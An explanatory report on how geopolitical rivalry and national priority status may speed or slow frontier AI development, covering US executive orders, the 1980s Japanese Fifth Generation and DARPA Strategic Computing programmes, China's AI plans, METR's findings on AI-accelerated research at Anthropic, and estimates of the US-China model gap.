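# Geopolitical pressure and national priority status as drivers of faster frontier AI development

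## What national priority status is and how it could speed up AI development

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building the next ones. A small number of companies and institutes, known as labs, train these models. The leading American labs are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the leading Chinese labs include DeepSeek and Alibaba. Governments have become the other main actors. The US and Chinese governments both treat leadership in AI as a matter of national security and international standing, while European governments worry about depending on American or Chinese companies.

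Observers disagree about how much national priority status speeds up AI development. It may give labs money, electricity and freedom from rules, and so lead to more capable models months or years sooner. It may also change little, because the labs already compete hard for customers, staff and investment.

That second rivalry is commercial competition, which commentators often confuse with state competition, the rivalry between governments. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, spoke in its *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (2026) of the race between OpenAI and Anthropic and of an "arguably" bigger one between the United States and China. Yet five weeks earlier, in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (2026), he had attributed American spending on compute (the processing power, mainly specialised chips in data centres, that trains and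 runs AI models) to competition among American labs. Each lab wants to be first to artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Chan cited estimates that spending on American data centres and compute would reach a trillion dollars or more in 2027.

### Formal acts and rhetoric

AI has national priority status when a government formally treats it as a strategic goal, as shown by plans, orders, budgets and exemptions. Speeches alone do not qualify. For example, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum has said that the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race", but the remark did not give any lab a permit or funding.

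The American claim to national priority status rests on firmer official acts. On 23 January 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which made it national policy to sustain American "dominance" in AI. It also called for an action plan and told officials to review policies stemming from the Biden administration's main AI order, which had already been revoked. The OECD's *Executive Order 14179* (2026), an entry in a database of AI policies, describes a shift from managing risk to removing barriers and promoting competition. The action plan followed in July 2025, along with three more orders, and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025) states that the president had made American leadership in AI "a national priority". However, ETO AGORA's *Executive Order on Removing Barriers To American Leadership In Artificial Intelligence*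 (2025) classes the January order as applying mainly to the government itself, so any benefit to the labs had to come indirectly, through what officials did next or stopped doing.

The importance of a government act is better judged by what it changes for AI labs than by its title or the rank of the person who signs it. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in federal usage (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence*, 2026). Outside government, superintelligence has a much narrower meaning: AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. The order covers official communications, websites and reports, and leaves existing laws unchanged (Free Press Journal, *'Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence'*, 2026). It also gave the president's science adviser 60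 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, 2026). Five days after signing the order, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on social media. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026), but the president had not said what powers it would have (The News International, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). Neither step by itself gives a lab chips, electricity, money or a lighter legal duty.

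### Whether "race" is the right word

The case for calling AI development a race between the United States and China starts from how close the two countries are and how much each could lose. Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, a paper for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, argues that their contest is first-past-the-post, with better models, more compute and more talent helping to decide which of them dominates. Other states, on this view, are in a different contest, since they can get AI good enough for their purposes without building frontier models. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count at least five American races with China. They think the United States leads narrowly in invention, with the best Chinese models only months behind, but is weaker in military use of AI, in spreading it through the economy and in supplying the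 world's AI infrastructure. They describe the fifth as a "race to the bottom" on safety that both sides should avoid. The case for a race is most persuasive for things that one side can have only if the other goes without, such as scarce advanced chips.

Critics reply that the word "race" misdescribes what the two countries are doing and serves those who use it. Kyle Chan thinks it "flattens everything", because Chinese policy puts more weight on diffusion, the spread of AI into ordinary use across an economy. R. David Edelman, a former White House official who took part in the same Brookings discussion, sees no finish line, since nobody will announce the day AGI arrives. He called the race more of an after-the-fact rationalisation of policy in America, but said the idea has deeper roots in Chinese politics. *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* (Kulacki, 2025)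 treats the race as a story that technology executives and their supporters in government tell. In CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin rejects the belief that China would press on and win if America slowed down. But Edelman accepts that some people on both sides sincerely see a race, and their belief may be enough to change how fast they work.

### How it could speed labs up

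Governments can fund research, sign contracts with labs or subsidise the inputs that labs need. Kahl and Mitre want the US government to make sure that labs have computing power, data, talent and energy. In May 2024, China announced a $47.5 billion fund for its chip industry, its third in a decade. In the United States, very large private investment reduces the relative importance of public money. Edelman says most investment in data centres comes from established technology companies' advertising and other revenue, with pension funds adding to it. A modest federal contract may therefore matter more for the confidence it gives other customers and lenders than for the money it provides.

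Priority status may help labs more by saving them time. A data centre needs land, building permits and a connection to the electricity grid, and Edelman describes the American wait for new grid power as immense. Companies are on course to finish far fewer projects than they have announced, partly because of permits and financing. One of the July 2025 orders is meant to make data centres easier to build (Omaar, 2025, *President Trump's AI Executive Orders Will Advance US Goals*). Getting a permit a year early can let a lab start using its chips a year early, but only if the chips, money and electricity are also ready.

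Loosening regulation can also speed up development, because a lab with fewer duties to test, document and report can release a model earlier and move staff to other work. Ryan Hass, who chaired the Brookings discussion, said the Trump administration often uses the race with China to explain both its drive for more energy and its wish to limit regulation of AI companies. But removing a rule speeds up a lab only to the extent that the rule was slowing it down.

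A government can also try to slow its rivals through export controls, which are laws that ban the sale of listed goods or technology to foreign buyers or require a license for it. Kyle Chan judges that American controls on chips limit the compute of Chinese labs and slow them in the near term. This protects an American lead, but it doesn't necessarily make American labs faster, since a lab with a more secure lead could take more care. The shortage of chips has also forced Chinese labs to learn to get more out of the chips they have.

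*The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, 2024) uses the idea of securitisation to explain how the argument "if we do not, China will" influences people. A speaker presents an issue as a threat to a community's existence, and if the audience accepts this, measures that were hard to justify before become legitimate. Werner saw labs and their investors move towards such language over the two years to 2024, and suggested that they wanted to avoid regulation, gain an advantage at home or profit from geopolitical conflict. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned that China would force American companies to hand over user data if it took the lead, and also called for public-private partnerships to build AI infrastructure. The argument gives legislators a reason to spend and to hold off on regulation. Investors may conclude that the state will support the industry, and researchers with doubts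 about safety may conclude that someone worse will build the technology anyway. Werner's evidence concerns the appeal to government, and the argument's effect on investors and staff is plausible but much harder to observe.

Werner adds that Chinese leaders hear the argument too. If they conclude that falling behind means permanent subjection, they have every reason to speed up AI development, which then gives Washington a reason to speed up further.

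A lab's beliefs about the size of its lead also affect how fast it moves. Edelman said the American lead in model capability is three, six or eighteen months, depending on whom one asks. A two-month safety test would use up most of a three-month lead but only a small part of an eighteen-month one, so a lab director who believes the lead is short will be more reluctant to run it. Officials can thus change a lab's behaviour just by persuading it that its rival is close, a mechanism studied in formal race models. Späth's observation that open-source models close most gaps within months could give a lab reason to hurry before its lead disappears, but also reason to doubt that being first is worth much.

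### How it could slow labs down

National priority status can also slow AI development. Researchers learn from one another's published methods, and Werner thought in 2024 that open publication by companies such as Meta had brought Chinese labs close to parity in knowing how to build the best models. American labs also benefit from this openness, but a government that regards models as strategic assets will want to end it. A model's weights, the numbers set during training, are the most sensitive because anyone who copies them has the model. Werner expected that fully securing them would probably require running frontier development and data centres at the security level of top-secret intelligence work.

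Security vetting would come with that. Labs recruit from many countries, and every background check delays a hire or rules one out. Werner cites the precedent of American physics during the Manhattan Project and the Cold War, when the state rejected some physicists and told many to comply or leave. State control can also redirect a lab towards what an agency wants, which may not be the most capable general model. Kahl and Mitre describe American security agencies as slow to buy and resistant to change, so a lab under their direction might slow down too.

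Limits on a country's own AI exports would reduce its labs' revenue. At the Munich Security Conference, Edelman heard Europeans ask what would happen if Washington restricted the models their companies depend on. Customers who fear this can switch to Chinese models that they can run themselves, and each sale lost abroad leaves an American lab with less to spend on compute. The argument that these effects would slow development relies more on historical analogy and reasoning about incentives than on measurements of AI labs.

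### Why the effect is hard to measure

It is hard to measure how much government backing speeds up a lab, because commercial competition alone would push the lab forward and nobody can observe the same lab in the same year with and without that backing. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. Even without government help, revenue would pay for compute, which makes better models, which bring in more revenue.

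AI itself is also speeding up AI development, because AI systems now do a growing share of the research that produces their more capable successors. This process is called recursive self-improvement, and the best public evidence of its speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff at METR, a California nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They concluded that on well-specified tasks, the kind that a computer can grade, Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. They guess that AI's help with the research accounts for about 80 per cent of the present acceleration.

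Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the numbers behind that conclusion. On Anthropic's version of a composite benchmark index, scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding the models of all developers lowers the figure to 1.4. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Progress has fairly clearly sped up, but the size of the speedup is uncertain, and it may not carry over to messier work.

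Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on that study, worked out what a doubling implies for the researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats a model's capability as the product of training compute and the efficiency of the methods that use it, so that their growth rates add:

growth in capability = growth in training compute + growth in efficiency of methods

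If the total rate of progress doubles while training compute grows as before, methods must improve at more than twice their old rate. Cotra suggests 2.5 to 3 times, then widens this to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of improvement rises with the square root of labour, so making it two to three times faster takes four to nine times as much labour. Because ideas also get harder to find, Cotra settles on roughly ten times as much labour, close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic staff informally report.

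By the same arithmetic, if a government doubled a lab's compute for experiments while its labour stayed fixed, the lab's methods would improve about 1.4 times as fast (the square root of two). That is a real gain, but a small one compared with the gain from a tenfold increase in labour.

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the doubling at Anthropic, as Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. This weakens the claim that federal help with infrastructure explains the change, because permits and power lines help by supplying compute. It doesn't rule the claim out, because experiments and AI research assistants also run on compute, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible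 bottlenecks. The timing alone could suggest that federal policy played a role, since METR's baseline period ended nine months after Trump's order of January 2025 and three months after the action plan. METR also thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025.

Labs' own publications are an unreliable guide to their pace. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 understated the acceleration. METR also judged it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

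### Four questions for each case

Four questions help separate a government's influence from these other forces. They apply equally to Japan's computing project of the 1980s and the slowdown debate of autumn 2026.

1. What did the state do? The answer should name formal acts and what they changed, such as a sum of money, a permit or a legal duty.
2. What did the labs do differently? A new building site, a changed release date or a dropped test counts for more than a chief executive's praise for a policy.
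3. Did development come sooner than it otherwise would have? This needs a comparison, perhaps with an earlier trend or with a similar lab that had no such help.
4. What else could explain the change? Commercial competition is always a candidate, and since late 2025 so is AI's own contribution to research.

The question about timing will often have only a rough answer. Even when a government clearly acted and a lab clearly responded, the date of the next model may not have changed, because something else, such as a late shipment of chips, was delaying the model.

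## Japan's Fifth Generation project and the American response, 1982 to 1993

States competed over AI once before, from 1982 to 1993. The contest began when Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) started a ten-year project to build computers that could reason. By 1984 the United States, Britain and the European Community had each responded with a research programme.

### What Japan set out to build

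MITI's earlier computer projects had helped Japanese manufacturers largely catch up with foreign ones by the late 1970s, and officials now wanted original research that other countries would also value. According to an account by the computer scientist Koichi Furukawa, reproduced in *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993), planners held well over a hundred meetings between 1979 and 1981 to choose the technology. The name "fifth generation" marked a break with four earlier generations of computers, the first built with vacuum tubes and the fourth with very dense chips.

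The planners based the project on logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules, and the computer answers a question by looking for a proof. For example, given a list of who is whose parent, and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, the computer can find anyone's grandparents without step-by-step instructions. Each use of a rule is one logical inference. Ordinary computers of the time carried out one instruction after another, but a computer can often try several rules independently. The planners therefore expected to speed up reasoning by spreading the work over many processors, an approach called parallel processing. They aimed to build a prototype with a thousand processors that would make between 100 million and a billion inferences per second. A typical workstation then made about 100,000 per second.

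MITI spent about 54 billion yen on the project: about 8 billion on three years of basic research, 22 billion on four years of work on subsystems, and the rest on the prototype, which took a year longer than planned. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, converts the total to about $417 million and puts the staff at around 100 young engineers, who worked at ICOT, a new central institute that MITI set up jointly with computer manufacturers. The budget was modest for the industry, since IBM alone spent about $1.5 billion on research and development in 1982.

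### How the plan raised budgets abroad

MITI presented the project at an international conference in October 1981. That autumn Robert Kahn, who ran the computing office of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), suggested a large new programme to the agency's director, Robert Cooper. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history that DARPA commissioned and later stopped funding, treats the timing as a coincidence. Kahn already believed that microelectronics, computer architecture and AI were ready for rapid progress. But when he requested $648 million to $730 million over six years in a September 1982 proposal, he justified the cost by pointing to competition with Japan.

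Cooper and Kahn visited the project and came back sure that Japan was far behind in AI and had chosen the wrong technical path. Cooper invoked the Japanese threat anyway in private talks with members of Congress. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," he later admitted.

Congress was more alarmed than DARPA. In a 1983 book, the AI researcher Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned that Japan was about to take over a technology invented in America. Feigenbaum, whose research DARPA had long funded, repeated the warning to a House committee. Anthony Battista, a leading staff member of the House Armed Services Committee, told Cooper that DARPA should spend substantially more than the $50 million it wanted for the first year. President Reagan signed the budget in December 1983, about two years after Kahn's first suggestion.

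DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), the plan for what became known as the Strategic Computing Initiative, estimated that the first five years would cost about $600 million, with annual spending to rise from $50 million in 1984 to $150 million in 1986. By 1993 DARPA had spent just over $1 billion, on top of its usual computing research. DARPA promised "machine intelligence" and three military applications: a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. Japan was only part of the reason for this spending. The United States was also in the middle of its largest peacetime increase in defence spending, which Roland and Shiman count among the forces that shaped the programme.

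American companies organised their own response. In early 1982 William Norris, chairman of the computer maker Control Data, called together 18 industry leaders. They formed the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a research consortium in Austin, Texas. Nineteen companies had joined by the time it opened in September 1983, and it received $300 million over the next eight years. Members chose which research programmes to fund, and those that funded a programme had exclusive licences to its patents for three years.

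Antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors, made some companies wary of joint research. IBM and AT&T stayed out of MCC, by one account because the Justice Department had recently investigated them. In 1984 Congress passed the National Cooperative Research Act, which cut by two-thirds the damages a research venture could owe in an antitrust case. More than 173 consortia had registered by 1991. Today, AI labs that wanted to agree to slow development would face a similar legal question.

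Britain sent a mission of officials, academics and business people to Japan in October 1981. The Alvey programme followed, running from 1984 to 1990 with a budget of about £350 million, of which the government paid some £200 million and industry the rest. It paid companies and universities to work together on chips, software, knowledge-based systems and user interfaces. The European Community's ESPRIT programme also began in 1984, out of concern about American as well as Japanese competition. Its first five-year phase cost about 1.5 billion ECU (the euro's predecessor), half of it paid by the Community.

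### What the programmes achieved

ICOT built five models of its "parallel inference machine", one with 512 processors, according to IPSJ, Japan's computing society. In *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, Tärnlund put their speed at about 100 million inferences per second. This was the bottom of the planned range, but he judged that the project had more than met its target. He conceded that the meaning of "inference" might have changed somewhat since the project began. According to ICOT's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project*, programs ran dozens to hundreds of times faster on the machines than on a single processor.

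Progress on intelligent applications was much weaker. The project's head, Kazuhiro Fuchi, told the Los Angeles Times (1989) that the main goal was now parallel processing, not language comprehension. Shapiro (1992), a logic programming researcher whom ICOT had invited to evaluate the project, concluded that its applications proved that the approach was practical but not that it was superior. ICOT had little time to develop them and wrote them in an artificial setting instead of leaving the work to people who needed the results. ICOT's software also ran only on its own special machines, which limited its influence. These criticisms are more credible because Shapiro admired the project and wanted MITI to keep funding it.

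The choice of logic programming caused trouble too. ICOT began with Prolog, an existing logic language, but found that it had no built-in way to run several processes at once. ICOT replaced it with a language that committed the computer to a rule once it had chosen one. This made parallel work easier, but the computer could no longer automatically go back and try another rule when a proof failed, an ability that had made Prolog attractive for AI. Meanwhile, ordinary processors improved so fast that general-purpose workstations overtook the project's specialized machines. In June 1992 the Japanese government offered the project's software free to anyone. A New York Times article reproduced in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan* reported that the project's technical approach had seemed wise in 1982 but conflicted with the industry's direction ten years later. The article also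 credited the project with training hundreds, perhaps thousands, of engineers.

DARPA also got useful components without the machine intelligence it had promised. The Navy received two expert systems for planning and analysis, which applied rules taken from human specialists. Work on speech recognition and natural language met or exceeded its 1983 goals, but DARPA cancelled the self-driving vehicle and the pilot's assistant.

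Roland and Shiman argue that the programme failed because each part depended on others that did not arrive. The vehicle needed software that could consistently interpret camera images, and nobody could write it. Programmers could build an expert system for one task, but not the general-purpose version the plan required. Managers tried at least eight schemes for coordinating the work, and budget cuts in 1986 and 1987 disrupted it further. DARPA then shifted its attention to raw computing speed and quietly closed the programme in June 1993.

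As early as 1984, in a Defense Science Board report, Frederick Brooks, who had led software development for IBM's System/360 computers, and Robert Everett, president of the research company MITRE, doubted that AI was as mature as DARPA supposed. Brooks recommended that the military focus on powerful small computers, which were already improving because of commercial demand.

The other programmes left a similar record of useful research and missed ambitions. MCC stopped work in 2000. Its best-known AI project, Cyc, tried to give computers common sense using everyday knowledge written down by hand, but it never produced general reasoning. Alvey strengthened ties between British companies and universities but did not secure an independent computer industry. In 1990 Fujitsu, one of the companies behind ICOT, bought 80 per cent of ICL, Britain's main computer maker. ESPRIT built lasting research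 partnerships, but Europe's large computer makers kept losing ground to foreign competitors.

### Whether AI came sooner

The rivalry did change how researchers worked. Competing companies pooled staff at MCC, and American universities received equipment and money that they would otherwise have lacked. DARPA's support also helped show that computers with very large numbers of processors could do practical work, which probably sped up that technology's development. Yet Thinking Machines, which had relied heavily on DARPA as a customer, filed for bankruptcy in 1994.

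Machine intelligence itself did not arrive sooner. Neither Japan nor the United States had put neural networks, the method behind today's frontier models, at the centre of its programme. Japan's next national computing project moved towards them. *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* describes its plan as almost identical to the 1982 one, with neural networks in place of logic. But neural networks needed far more data and computing power than anyone had in 1992, and commercial markets later supplied most of both.

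America's lead over Japan in AI and software engineering grew during the decade, which could suggest that the American response worked. Roland and Shiman give Strategic Computing some of the credit, along with chip makers, software companies and other research programmes. They also note that some of the programme's supporters thought Japan was already on the wrong path before the United States mobilised.

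The "missile gap" is an earlier case of Americans overestimating a rival. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, US intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviets could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. President Eisenhower expanded American missile programmes under the resulting pressure, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. In September 1961, using satellite photographs, the agencies cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25, which meant the United States was ahead. By then Kennedy had already asked Congress for more Minuteman and Polaris missiles. The country got them quickly because engineers knew how to build them. A bigger budget for DARPA paid for more attempts at a thinking machine, with no assurance that any would succeed, because its researchers did not know how to build one.

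### How today's setting differs

Frontier AI falls between these two cases. Labs have a method that improves fairly reliably with more compute, so money buys capability more directly than it did in 1983, though progress still depends on new ideas. The disappointments of the 1980s are therefore weak evidence that government support cannot speed up labs now.

The source of the money has changed even more since the early 1980s, when Cooper and Kahn toured the country to promote their programme and computer companies showed little interest. Cooper thought the companies lacked vision. Roland and Shiman suspect that they disliked government red tape, feared antitrust trouble and wanted research that would pay off within three to five years. As a result, long-range AI research depended heavily on government money.

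Private companies and their investors now pay for most frontier AI development. The trillion dollars or more that Kyle Chan cited for 2027 is hundreds of times what Strategic Computing cost over a decade, even after adjusting for inflation. Another programme the size of Strategic Computing would hardly change a leading lab's budget, so help with permits, electricity and rules now matters more than government funding. Cooper's use of Japan also suggests that officials may cite a foreign rival to win such help without believing that the rival is ahead.

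## China's national AI plans and what they ask of Chinese labs

China's central government has issued plans for AI since at least 2016. It backs many technical methods at once and leaves companies to choose among them, whereas Japan's Fifth Generation project relied on a single method. It also prioritizes getting AI into factories, hospitals and government offices over building the most capable model.

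### What the plans order

In May 2016 the government adopted a three-year AI plan as part of a wider internet campaign. An English translation is available as CSET's *“Internet+” Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*. A year later the State Council, China's cabinet, set much larger goals. The State Council's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) has targets for three dates:

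- By 2020, Chinese AI would be level with the world's most advanced, and the core AI industry would be worth more than 150 billion yuan.
- By 2025, some Chinese technologies and applications would lead the world, and the core industry would be worth more than 400 billion yuan.
- By 2030, China would be the world's primary centre of AI innovation, with a core industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan (roughly $145 billion).

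The yuan figures measure the size of an industry, so a country could reach them by selling enough face-recognition systems, without training a frontier model. The State Council admitted that China lacked high-end chips, core algorithms and major original results. It gave companies the main say over technical routes. The five research fields it named for early progress included swarm intelligence and autonomous systems, but not large language models, the technology behind today's frontier labs.

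The "AI Plus" programme followed in August 2025. The State Council (2025) told ministries and provinces to bring AI into six fields: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. It aims for adoption of new smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. To support these targets, it called for better chips, very large computing clusters, long-term state investment and public purchasing. It also encouraged universities to give students course credit for contributing to open-source projects.

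Ministries then issued narrower orders to carry out the programme. The order for manufacturing, which CSET translated as *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, requires officials to select 1,000 benchmark enterprises. The industry minister told the March 2026 legislative session that AI in manufacturing was a mandatory goal, according to City News Service's *As China Maps the Future, AI Keeps Popping Up Everywhere*.

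At the same session, the National People's Congress approved a five-year plan for 2026 to 2030, available in English as EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan*. The government promises to develop high-performance AI chips, expand national computing hubs, buy and lease computing services, and build datasets for training. It promises only feasibility studies for the very large computing clusters that frontier training needs. The plan's most concrete target in this area is again economic. Kreab's *Weekly China Insight* (2026) reports that the digital economy's share of GDP should rise to 12.5 per cent.

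The AI chapters of China's 15th Five-Year Plan contain no budget. Ben Murphy, who manages translations at Georgetown University's CSET, called the plan "long on aspirations and short on specifics" in DigiChina's specialist forum *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). The plan's effect on labs therefore depends on what ministries, banks and local governments do with it.

### Which tools help a frontier lab

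Public money reaches labs mainly through other institutions. In the five-year plan, the government promises larger tax deductions for research, easier stock-market listings and full use of its National Venture Capital Guidance Fund. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute told DigiChina that some large banks were aiming for about 30 per cent growth in loans to innovative companies. The labs Zhipu and MiniMax had already gone public, and Triolo expected Moonshot to follow. Such funding speeds labs up by letting them hire and build earlier, but it does less for a lab that is short of chips, because American law forbids the lab to buy certain processors.

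Subsidised computing has a mixed effect on frontier development. Public purchasing gives computing companies a reliable customer, and leasing spares a lab the cost of building its own data centre. But the government says it aims to lower costs for small and medium-sized companies. That spreads AI through the economy, whereas frontier training needs thousands of advanced chips working together in one place.

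Local governments have made the shortage worse. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China wrote for DigiChina that they raced to build data centres to meet official targets, often without checking local demand or grid capacity. State companies and agencies also preferred to run their own machines. As a result, many small installations competed for scarce AI chips. The five-year plan gives central planners more control over where new capacity goes, and Beijing is building a national network to send work to underused sites. Schaefer considers this a better use of state power than trying to hurry chip engineers, whose work the state can do little more to speed up. If the effort succeeds, labs should find it easier to rent computing power, though many scattered sites will still not replace a single large cluster.

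Pressure to use domestic chips probably slows frontier labs now, because adapting a model to weaker or less familiar hardware takes engineers away from improving it. The Ministry of Finance has proposed a 20 per cent advantage for domestic products in government purchasing, so officials would assess a Chinese server costing 100,000 yuan as if it cost 80,000. Some data centres that run Chinese AI chips have reportedly had their power costs cut by up to half. Charles Sun, a fellow at the Yale School of Management, told DigiChina that Zhipu adapted its models to chips from Huawei and Cambricon because public-sector customers in effect require it, and that Alibaba's cloud business has shipped hundreds of thousands of its own AI chips. The pressure may help labs later, if domestic factories can supply chips that no foreign government can cut off.

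Chinese leaders have pressed labs to use domestic hardware but have not applied the same pressure to training methods, according to the *China Bulletin* (2026) from the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress. Companies including Anthropic have accused Chinese labs of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Beijing's tolerance speeds labs up because distillation lets them gain capability at low cost.

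The published plans mostly favour openness on staff and foreign investment. The government promises an immigration system for highly skilled technologists and easier conditions for foreign venture capital, and the AI Plus programme encourages companies to retain employees with shares and stock options. These measures should help labs. But officials can also discourage travel or block a foreign takeover without announcing it in a plan, and labs would then lose contacts, recruits or investors.

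Content and safety rules add work before a release. The five-year plan calls for stronger systems of algorithm registration, transparency and security assessment. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, argues that such rules slow companies less than it might appear. Chinese regulators usually let a new technology spread and step in once its harms are visible, and they have treated generative AI this way. The danger for labs is a sudden shift to strict enforcement. Zhang notes that an earlier crackdown on technology companies frightened investors and entrepreneurs.

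### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

The Chinese government gives general AI little attention in its planning documents, so people who claim that China is racing to superintelligence are confusing the government with the country's labs. In the five-year plan, the government devotes one clause to "exploring pathways towards general AI". Johanna Costigan, a writer on Chinese technology, points out that the Chinese term refers to AI with general uses, while American definitions of AGI usually stress human-like intelligence. The government did not mention the idea in its annual work report for 2026. The five-year plan also sets the goal of a "brain-inspired general intelligence system", but lists it under brain science, among long-term research areas that include nuclear fusion and deep-sea exploration.

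Outside analysts mostly see China's strategy as one of diffusion. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) contrasts an American bet on the most capable models with a Chinese bet on rapid adoption, cheap open models and exports. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* says Chinese developers compete on measures other than raw capability because of both constraints on the industry and government policy. If the constraints are the main reason, a Chinese lab that obtained enough chips would behave more like an American one.

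Some Chinese labs already aim to build frontier AI. Liang Wenfeng, the chief executive of DeepSeek, has publicly said he wants to create AGI. In July 2026 Moonshot presented Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Shen (2026), in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, reported that analysts thought it could narrow the gap with the United States to weeks. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, found that Kimi K3 cost about as much per task as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cost $1.04, while DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.04. A company that wanted only cheap, adequate AI would have little reason to build a model like Kimi K3.

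Official statements can also make AI development sound like a race. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reported that the government promised "extraordinary measures" to make China a leader in AI and other fields. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute sees a strong resemblance to the American action plan, since both governments treat AI as crucial to strategic competition and want to accelerate its development. However, a government that wants faster progress isn't necessarily aiming for superintelligence.

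A secret programme would not appear in a public plan, but it would need an enormous concentration of advanced chips, which Chinese labs lack and the government is only studying how to assemble. The evidence better fits a government that wants widespread use of AI and independence from foreign suppliers, alongside several labs that want to reach the frontier. Beijing helps those labs through funds and listings, but it has not organised the country around reaching it.

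### How far behind Chinese models are

Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, according to Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index. In data through December 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months.

Measurements from 2026 of how far Chinese models trail the frontier vary widely, partly because they measure different things. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind (CAISI, 2026). The same month, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) gave the best Chinese models 54 points on its index, against 60 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

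The gap between US and Chinese models looks smaller when expressed as a percentage. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) cites a gap of 2.7 per cent from Stanford's AI Index. ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate fell to 6 per cent in June, from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. In October the state newspaper's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 per cent. None of these figures can be converted into months. Two models can also score almost the same on questions that are easy for both and still differ greatly on hard ones.

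The gap is much wider in the newest results, which AI entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng compares in a December 2026 TMTPost article, *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"). On the Artificial Analysis index, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65, and OpenAI's and Google's best models score 62. The top Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47 and ranks twelfth. But Artificial Analysis made its test harder in late October by adding real software projects, scientific research tasks and more unpublished questions. The same Kimi model had ranked fourth on the previous version.

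Qi thinks the new test reveals a weakness that older ones missed, so the sudden drop does not mean that Chinese labs lost a year of progress in a few weeks. There was earlier evidence for this. In July, when general rankings suggested near parity, Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent in a British and American study of cyberattack ability, while the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The gap seems to be small on familiar tasks and large on long, difficult ones, which matter more for automating research.

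Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November that the gap could reach nine months, and blamed American export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation. Qi also stresses compute, and says the shortage now hurts more because of how labs train agents. A lab has an agent attempt a task many times in a simulated software environment and rewards the attempts that succeed. This uses a great deal of compute even after the basic model is finished, so an efficient design saves less than it once did.

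These accounts do not show how much of the gap comes from compute. Epoch AI's figures for 2025 suggest that compute is an important cause but a poor predictor for any single model. The figures measure training compute in FLOP, the number of basic calculations in a training run.

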